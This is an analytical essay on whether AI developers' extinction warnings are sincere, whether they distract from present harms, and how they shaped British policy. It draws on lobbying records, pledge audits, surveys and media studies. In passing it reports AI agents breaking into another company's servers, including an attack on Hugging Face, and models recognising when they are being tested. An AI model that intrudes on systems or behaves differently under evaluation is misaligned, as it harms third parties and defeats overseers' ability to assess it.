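Andreessen's main charge was that companies would use people who sincerely feared AI as cover to get rules that kept out start-ups. He described this with the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was harmful, while bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. He gave the example of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger.

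Economists call this outcome regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. It can happen even if every rule is sensible, because complying often costs a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in testing and legal fees. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, and all of it for a start-up with revenue of $20 million. Altman's proposal of May 2023 exempted small companies below a threshold, but a start-up that wanted to challenge OpenAI would eventually have to cross it.

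Andreessen has interests too, since his firm invests in start-ups that such rules might burden. He accepted that exposing people's motives does not refute their arguments, and he offered two of his own. The first was that AI is not alive and can no more want to kill people than a toaster can. The attack on Hugging Face's servers is a good answer to that, because the agents did not have to be alive to break into another company's computers. The second was that nobody had said what would prove the fear wrong, or how anyone would know that a model was becoming dangerous. That complaint was fair in June 2023, when hardly any developer had published a threshold for dangerous abilities.

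The remaining possibility is that the people who warn are sincere but mistaken. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that many AI researchers seriously believe in the danger, and that people have been thinking and writing about it since the mid-2000s. Andreessen called the movement a cult, which explains little, since a group can have the habits of a cult and still be right about something. But many of the people who warn know one another, read the same authors and have worked in the same few companies, so they could easily mistake hearing a claim repeated for having it confirmed.

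### How much a warning should change one's mind

A costly signal is a statement or act that requires a sacrifice people would not make unless they meant it. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often people give it when the claim behind it is true than when it is false. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates of how AI companies behave.

Imagine 1,000 firms, of which 200 have real evidence that their product is dangerous. An outsider who knows only this would put the chance that any one firm has such evidence at 20%. Suppose that warning the public does a firm almost no harm and brings some publicity, so 60% of the firms with evidence issue a warning, and so do 40% of the firms without it. Of the 440 warnings, 120 have evidence behind them, so a warning raises the outsider's estimate only from 20% to 27%.

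Now suppose a warning costs a firm money, perhaps because it must also stop selling the product for a year. Fewer firms warn, but those without evidence have much less reason to accept that loss. If the warning rates fall to 30% for firms with evidence and 5% for firms without it, then 60 firms with evidence and 40 without it warn, and the estimated chance that a firm that warns has evidence rises to 60%.

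| Kind of warning | Warnings from the 200 firms with evidence | Warnings from the 800 firms without | Chance that a firm that warns has evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 120 | 320 | 27% |
| Costly | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Costly, but many firms believe in the danger without evidence | 60 | 200 | 23% |

The last row covers sincere error, where a quarter of the firms without evidence are so convinced of the danger that they issue a warning despite the cost. Their warnings are honest, but a warning barely changes the outsider's estimate, because the cost only deters firms that don't believe what they say, not those that are mistaken.

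Many warnings that require little sacrifice could together be as strong evidence as one that requires a large sacrifice, if they were independent. Each warning of the first kind in the example multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so five independent warnings about the same danger would raise a probability of 20% to about 65%. If five people are repeating an argument they all read in the same place, their warnings together provide little more evidence than one.

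### Beliefs older than the products

The main problem with the marketing explanation is that the fear came before the products. In 2015, when he had no AI company to promote, Altman wrote a blog post calling superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. He said less about extinction once he had products to sell. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts that post with his 2023 address to Congress, in which he left out extinction and listed milder concerns such as privacy. If he had been using extinction to advertise, he would hardly have left it out of his most widely watched appearance. Marketing also cannot explain why professors with nothing to sell signed the extinction statement, or why so many researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave extinction a chance of at least 5%.

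But the age of the belief also weakens the argument for trusting developers. If Altman feared AI in 2015, his fear in 2023 cannot have come mainly from something he saw inside GPT-4. People who would have warned anyway belong in the last row of the table. Hinton is a partial exception because he changed his mind, but he did so after comparing brains with neural networks, which anyone could have done without access to secret results at Google.

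### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

Andreessen advised people to watch what AI developers do instead of listening to what they say. The European Union was writing its AI Act in May and June 2023, while Altman was touring capitals and calling for global regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) shows what OpenAI had been telling European officials, using documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests.

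The main dispute over the EU's AI Act was about the label "high risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. It opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose output could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in schools and hiring, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment and gave makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties.

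Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summarised OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views, and that it supported the goal of safe AI. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he soon said it had no plans to leave.

OpenAI's argument for lighter rules in the paper can be reconciled with Altman's later request for licences. OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman spoke to the Senate, and he wanted licences for models far more capable than GPT-3. A person can think that GPT-3 needs few rules and that far more capable models need many. Still, the company asked for heavy rules when they were only an idea, after arguing for lighter ones when a real law threatened to impose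 heavy ones.

The lobbying fits ordinary self-interest better than a plan to shut out rivals. Lighter duties on general models would also have helped OpenAI's smaller competitors. However, Microsoft and Google, which lobbied for similar changes, did want the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to risky tasks, and those companies are often smaller. A plan to shut out rivals also makes Altman's later change of mind hard to explain. If he had wanted licences in 2023 to keep rivals out, they would have been at least as useful to him in 2025, when he had more rivals. Yet that year he called approval in advance "disastrous".

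### Pledges kept and dropped

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade, and that nobody knew how to control it. The company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the problem in four years, and dedicated 20% of the compute it had secured so far to the effort.

Ten months later, both men had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20% and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

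OpenAI's wording was ambiguous. Nobody told the team whether the 20% meant 5% in each of four years or most of it in the last year. OpenAI also dedicated the compute to the problem, not only to the team, and expected other teams to contribute. On a generous reading, the deadline could still have been ahead when the team ended. But the promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later. It is hard to believe that a company fully convinced of its own warning would have found this too expensive.

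Kahn also reports that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that the company had never enforced it and that it was changing the paperwork. While the provision lasted, public criticism from former employees was more credible because they risked losing money by speaking, and their silence was poor evidence that they had no concerns.

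*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, covering 16 companies and the eight commitments that companies made at the White House from July 2023 onwards. It splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find dangers. Two researchers looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the answers before discussing the rest with their colleagues.

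| Company | Questions satisfied, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 |
| Anthropic | 24 |
| Google | 23 |
| Microsoft | 22 |
| Amazon | 20 |
| Meta | 20 |
| Average of all 16 | 16 |
| Apple, which joined a year late | 4 |

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the extinction statement, and their companies took the top three places. That is mild evidence that they meant it, but a signature was not a reliable guide. Stability AI, whose chief executive had also signed, satisfied only 11 questions, while Meta, whose leaders had not signed, satisfied 20. A company could also earn many of the points cheaply. Every company satisfied the question about reporting what its models can do, which is good advertising anyway. The scores were much worse on protecting a model's parameters from theft, which costs money and attracts no customers. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and the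 average was 17%. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

Some companies may have protected their models well without disclosing how, because describing safeguards can help attackers get around them. Wang and colleagues measured only what companies had disclosed. They also scored leniently, giving Meta the point for protecting children even though encryption on its platforms hides abuse from investigators. Even so, OpenAI failed the question about empowering its trust and safety teams.

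Anthropic's promise to pause looked like the most expensive pledge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. The policy had real effects, including stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

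Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake and that the company should aim for goals instead, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz). Semafor quotes a board member who did not want Anthropic to keep "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

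In the story behind that phrase, Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. A promise to pause should have guarded against the temptation to compete, and Anthropic had described the danger of a race six months before it made the promise. Critics add that the original policy did not make a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe. Even so, a company gives up little by making a promise it can withdraw when keeping it becomes difficult, so outsiders should treat such promises as weak evidence until a company has lost something by keeping one. By that standard, Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to delay its next model by at least six weeks is better evidence than its policy.

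### What laboratory staff said in September 2026

Employees can sometimes give up more than their companies do to issue a warning. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

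Coxon's charge was narrower than his most quoted words suggest. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that a company under such pressure would eventually cut corners.

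There is little reason to doubt that Coxon meant his statement, which cost him money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had some stake in the industry's success, but someone trying to raise the value of those shares would be unlikely to start by accusing the company of recklessness.

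Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Besides giving his estimate of over 10%, Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on how people can supervise very capable models, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

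Critics quickly called Hubinger's post another advertisement. Axios reported that many people saw it as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The post came weeks before a public offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Others thought the companies wanted regulation that would protect their dominance. VandeHei and Allen disagreed because they had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. The two admitted, however, that the warnings were impossible to check.

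Hubinger's claim that AI could kill everyone may work as marketing because it advertises AI's power. Marketing is a weaker explanation for his claim that his employer has no plan for controlling AI, which is unlikely to attract investors. However, the post seems to have done him little harm. He kept his job, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". At a company founded by people who fear AI, agreeing with a frightened colleague may be easy.

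Marks's remark about seniority is harder to interpret. Senior employees may worry more because they see more evidence. It may also be that more of them joined early because they were already worried. And they usually own more shares, so a cynic would expect them to be the keenest promoters. Outsiders could distinguish these explanations only by learning what the senior employees had seen and when they started to worry.

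The size of the reaction does not show whether the claim is true. Paddo counted 169 million views for Coxon's thread, about 28 times as many as for Leike's similar resignation post in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, mentions a possible explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg also thinks many Americans were ready to listen in 2026 because they already disliked data centres.

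Support from well-known researchers is better evidence than view counts, but it was not independent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Christiano is an expert on the subject, but he is also a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, and joined OpenAI's board in the same week. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. They too share employers and have read much of the same work, but it would be surprising if so many people in several competing companies were all pretending to be worried.

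### "Better that we build it than others"

If the developers are sincere, they owe an explanation for continuing to build the thing they fear. The usual one is that somebody else would build it less carefully. It is a respectable argument, but it needs four premises:

1. Other companies will build dangerously capable AI whether or not this company does.
2. This company would build it more safely than they would.
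3. By staying near the front, it can also make the others safer.
4. Its presence does not speed up the race so much that the added danger outweighs these benefits.

If any single company stopped in 2026, others would almost certainly carry on. The leading American developers are within a few months of one another, so the rest would soon replace its models. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap, in which everyone believes the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. The more companies continue because they expect others to, the truer that expectation becomes. But the expectation concerns only what happens if one company stops alone, so it gives no reason to oppose a law that would make all of them stop or slow down together.

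It is much less certain that this company would be safer, because every company can believe this about itself and they cannot all be right. Musk and Amodei both left OpenAI and later started rival companies, so people who distrusted the existing laboratories created more of them. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's charge that Anthropic is racing to be first because it believes it is the only responsible company. Coxon also told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped to justify pushing ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI differed by one question in the study of the White House commitments, and METR attributed only a little of the low risk from Anthropic's models to its safeguards. The companies may still differ in important ways, but outsiders have not been able to confirm that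 the differences are large.

There is better evidence that a leading company can influence the others. GovAI notes that company policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company without a leading model would probably have had less influence on those laws, and could not have tested its safety methods on its own frontier models. But a leading company can also weaken its competitors' commitments to safety. When the company best known for promising to pause decides that it can't, its competitors have a good excuse not to make the same promise.

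The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Suppose that without a careful company, the first superintelligent AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company joins the race with an even chance of finishing first, and its AI would carry a risk of only 10%, so the average risk falls to 15%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises every developer's risk by a third, the average returns to 20% and the careful company has not reduced the risk. These numbers are also illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. OpenAI had some warning of this problem in 2023, when the forecasters it consulted predicted that delaying GPT-4 would reduce the pressure to race.

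A company that uses this defence judges all four premises itself and earns billions of dollars from one of the answers. Its employees may reason carefully and still go wrong, because they spend their days among people who already accept the conclusion.

The defence answers the popular objection that nobody who believed in the danger would work on AI. A frightened person could sincerely accept the four premises and still work at Anthropic, but a person who cared only about money would work there too, so developers' continued work on AI does not show whether they are sincere. Their behaviour is more informative when fear and profit would lead them to act differently, as when they decide whether to use scarce chips for safety research or support a rule that would slow down every developer, including themselves. OpenAI did poorly on both in the years after 2023, though its decision to pause training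 its most capable models in September 2026 was a real sacrifice.

### Belief and danger

The warnings are strong evidence that many researchers at the leading companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. Many of them believed this before they had anything to sell, and some have given up money or a career over it. The evidence is weaker for the chief executives, because the warnings have also brought them attention and influence, and their companies have sometimes dropped promises that became expensive. A chief executive can be both sincere and self-interested. Altman, for example, may have feared superintelligence since 2015 and also enjoyed being the person building it.

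The warnings are much weaker evidence that the danger is real. Most of them rest on arguments that anyone can read and assess, and such an argument does not become stronger because a chief executive repeats it. Inside knowledge adds evidence only when a speaker reports something an outsider could not have seen. For example, Hubinger has no special way of knowing whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 1%, but he is one of the best-placed people in the world to know whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence. Similarly, Coxon could observe that models recognise when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", though he cannot know what will happen by 2030. An outside evaluator with an employee's access could check both reports within weeks.

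## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Several researchers who study the harm AI already causes objected in 2023 that warnings of extinction take attention away from it. A warning can do this damage even if it is sincere and correct, so most of the objection does not depend on whether the people who warned of extinction were honest.

### The objection in 2023

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in its support. The paper argued that large language models string likely words together without understanding them, and described costs such as bias and heavy energy use. Its authors wanted nothing to do with the letter. On 31 March 2023 Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. They wrote that the letter's hypothetical risks came from longtermism,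 the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, which they said ignored "the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today". They named three:

- Companies exploit workers and take other people's data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few firms.
- Synthetic text and images spread everywhere, repeating old prejudices and making information less trustworthy.
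- A few people gain more power, which makes society less equal.

They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants under automated surveillance at borders, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what the models produce. They also thought talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts blame from companies to machines. If people say an AI system unfairly rejected a job applicant, they may forget that a company built it and an employer chose to use it.

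Gebru and colleagues went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of these ongoing harms, since it raised both propaganda and companies' liability. The dispute was over priorities. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023).

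In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that fear of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They say it also argued that this fear lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

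The objection contains three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- **Displacement.** Attention is limited, so extinction takes time, space and money that present harms would otherwise have received. To test this, researchers need to know how legislators, editors and funders divided their attention before and after the warnings.
- **Control of the debate.** Talk of extinction puts executives in charge of the discussion. The evidence would be a record of who testified and whom journalists quoted, and whether the warnings changed it.
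- **Excuse.** Companies look responsible about the future and so escape blame for what their products do now. This requires evidence that the public or regulators treat them more leniently.

### Experiments on what people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best-known test of whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

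One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate risks, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

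The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. If talk of extinction reduces other worries, these numbers should be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
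|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. That fall is the only sign of distraction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The range of effects compatible with the third study, calculated from its published p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large effect on these ratings therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible, so the paper's title is slightly stronger than its results support.

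Participants in every group of the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly found that extinction messages had not produced lasting public engagement, and that people were more concerned about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes Hoes and Gilardi's result to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments cannot show that much, because participants could rate both dangers ten out of ten, whereas legislators have limited time, editors limited space and foundations limited budgets. The survey also asked every participant about immediate harms, including those who had just read only about extinction, and so gave them a reminder that readers of a front page filled with extinction would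 not get.

### Newspapers

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles using language related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT appeared. More of them also mentioned "AI risks" without specifying which ones, so the increase could have helped either those warning of extinction or those concerned with present harms.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects by type of danger. The articles were published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and each could count in several categories.

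| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic risks, such as job losses | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

These figures are rough, because a language model sorted the articles and its labels often differed from those of the human coders. They also combine almost three years of articles, so they cannot show whether attention to one subject reduced attention to another. But they make it hard to argue that extinction dominated the news. The complaint of neglect is strongest for environmental damage, which got about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk, though economic risks got far more than either.

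*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Three researchers divided up and read the 74 pieces that were really about AI. Short-term risks were central to 31 of these and long-term or existential risks to 11, while the other 32 did not argue about risk. Both kinds of risk received more attention after ChatGPT's release, but discussion of short-term risks grew faster, which is the opposite of what one would expect if talk of extinction were displacing concern about present harms.

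An exchange in the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* suggests that an alarming article can give critics an occasion to write about other harms. On 18 February 2023 the newspaper printed an article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it printed another whose title, in English, was roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". One of the study's researchers had co-written the second piece, so a colleague classified it. The study's 74 opinion pieces, all from one country, are a small sample and do not cover ordinary news.

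### Research and money

The strongest evidence that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms comes from AI companies' own research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly studied alignment and pre-release testing, and paid less attention to bias. Only about 4% of their papers on generative AI, and 6% of the universities', dealt with risks and uses such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance.

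Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk, but their counts cannot separate the effects of the two. Training on human feedback is alignment research, but it also made ChatGPT something people wanted to use, so a company that cared nothing about extinction would have paid for it. The same company would have had good reason not to publish research on bias in its products, since that research might help someone sue.

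In academic research as a whole, neither AI ethics nor AI safety has pushed out the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at 12 conferences since 2020. But more than 80% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, so attention to one kind of harm may not much help those working on the other, even if it does not hurt them.

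Swoboda and colleagues also point out that organisations working on present harms kept their funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's research institute, $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.1 million over two years. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. These organisations did not lose funding immediately, but foundations take months to decide on grants, and nobody knows what they would have given without the warnings.

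### Who has the floor

The claim that executives dominate the debate is largely true of the US Senate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six AI hearings held in 2023 and 2024 by the subcommittee that heard Altman. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry.

It is much less clear that talk of extinction gave them this position. Altman, for example, did not mention extinction in his testimony. Leach also cites research by Ari Waldman, who found that executives had promoted their preferred idea of privacy at more than 15 hearings of another Senate committee between 2015 and 2020. Swoboda and colleagues say that tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their industries while playing down the dangers. Senators seem to invite executives because their companies are powerful, whatever the executives say about the future. Two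 of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so present harms were on the agenda even with many industry witnesses.

State governments have shown still less interest in extinction. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from AI committees in 18 states. Of these reports, 61% mentioned discrimination or toxic content, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The reports discussed AI's benefits at greater length than its risks, so enthusiasm for AI competed for attention more than fear of extinction did.

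In Sweden, academics wrote eight of the 11 opinion pieces on long-term risk. Company employees wrote only one on their own and two with academics, and politicians wrote none.

### Whether warnings excuse companies

Swoboda and colleagues examined the effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction. For each one, they asked whether it had happened, whether such talk had caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, and investors' money could also pay for work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and some of their evidence consists of single examples, so their conclusion is more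 convincing as a criticism of weak reasoning than as proof that no distraction occurred.

They are least convincing on whether warnings help companies escape blame. They think frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people want more of it. That is reasonable, but people might want strict rules for future models and still trust the company that asked for them. A direct test, which nobody seems to have run, would show some participants a company's warning about extinction and then ask all participants how severely to punish the company for a discriminatory product.

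OpenAI's lobbying in Europe fits the critics' claim best, because some of the exemptions the company sought were for schools and hiring, where biased software can already do harm. But the lobbying began before Altman's best-known warnings, and there is no evidence that the warnings helped it succeed. Warnings have not protected AI developers from lawsuits either. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright suits against them by the spring of 2025.

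Companies can also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Doubting those predictions did not make Meta more careful about present harms. Strauss and colleagues report that Meta later allowed its chatbots to engage in explicit romantic role-play, even though another company, Character.AI, was facing lawsuits over bots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

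### Shared rules and real conflicts

In August 2023, the doctoral researchers Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Critics focused on present harms and those worried about extinction had already asked for some of the same rules. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to label synthetic media and answer for what their products do, and the pause letter also called for watermarks and liability. A duty to report serious incidents would help each side, because it could expose both a hiring program that rejects women and an agent that breaks into another company's servers.

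Transparency is a harder case because the details that would help outsiders find bias or stolen work might also help a rival or a criminal build a dangerous model. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, but OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret, citing safety as well as competition. Giving the information only to inspectors would reduce this conflict, but artists could not check for themselves whether a company had used their work.

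Swoboda and colleagues concede another trade-off. Removing racist and toxic text from training data may make a model less offensive, but someone worried about loss of control may think it does nothing to stop the model from pursuing the wrong goals. Laboratories must decide which work their engineers do first. Regulators face a similar choice, since rules that cover only the largest models would not apply to a small program that screens job applicants or welfare claims.

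How to divide effort between preventing extinction and addressing present harms depends on how likely extinction is, which better data on newspaper coverage and grants cannot settle. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to an editorial in *Nature*, criticises the editors for ignoring the consequences of being wrong. A 5% risk may justify some loss of attention to other harms, but if the risk is practically zero, time spent on it is wasted even when no other cause suffers.

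## How the warnings reached governments

The developers' warnings of 2023 helped to put AI catastrophe on the government agenda in Britain and, to a lesser extent, in the United States, but they had much less effect on policy. Political scientists distinguish agenda-setting, the process by which a problem gets officials' serious attention, from deciding what to do about it. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a standard book on the subject, argues that even a severe problem won't produce action unless somebody has a workable proposal ready and the people in power want to act.

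Even the effect on agendas is hard to prove, because officials were discovering ChatGPT in the same months. Four tests help:

- Officials should have begun to discuss catastrophe soon after the warnings, not before them.
- Official documents should contain phrases or ideas that came from the people giving the warnings.
- Officials should say that the warnings influenced them.
- There should be a good explanation for cases in which similar warnings came and governments did not act.

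None of these is decisive alone. For example, a minister may quote a famous scientist to justify something the minister already wanted to do.

### Britain

British officials had known about fears of an AI catastrophe for years. The national AI strategy of September 2021 said that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but little followed. On 29 March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which mentioned existential risk only in passing. It proposed no new regulator or immediate new law, and asked existing regulators to apply general principles such as fairness and transparency. News of the pause letter broke the same day, so the white paper is a fair record of what the government thought before the 2023 warnings had reached many people.

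Ten weeks later Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety.

| Date in 2023 | What the developers and their allies did | What the British government did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | News of the pause letter breaks | Publishes the white paper |
| 24 April | | Announces £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models |
| 24 May | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei meet Sunak | Mentions "existential threats" in its statement on the meeting |
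| 30 May | Sign the extinction statement | |
| 7 June | | Announces the summit |
| 26 October | | Announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Attend the summit | Publishes the Bletchley Declaration |

Sunak's response fits the warnings in both timing and wording. Just after the extinction statement appeared, he said that people would be concerned by such reports, that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and that he had discussed it with the companies the week before. In his speech on 26 October, he read out the statement word for word and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely.

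When the government announced the taskforce in April, its aims were partly commercial and included building Britain's own ability in AI. In June Sunak appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to run it. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* asking companies to slow the race to what he called God-like AI. Under him the taskforce concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

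Sunak had other motives too. He told a technology conference in June that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. A summit would cost little and let a middle-sized country lead on an important subject. The warnings supplied the subject, and Britain could plausibly lead on it because DeepMind was in London and neither the United States nor China had yet claimed the role. If Sunak was already looking for such an opportunity, the warnings influenced the summit's subject more than his decision to hold one.

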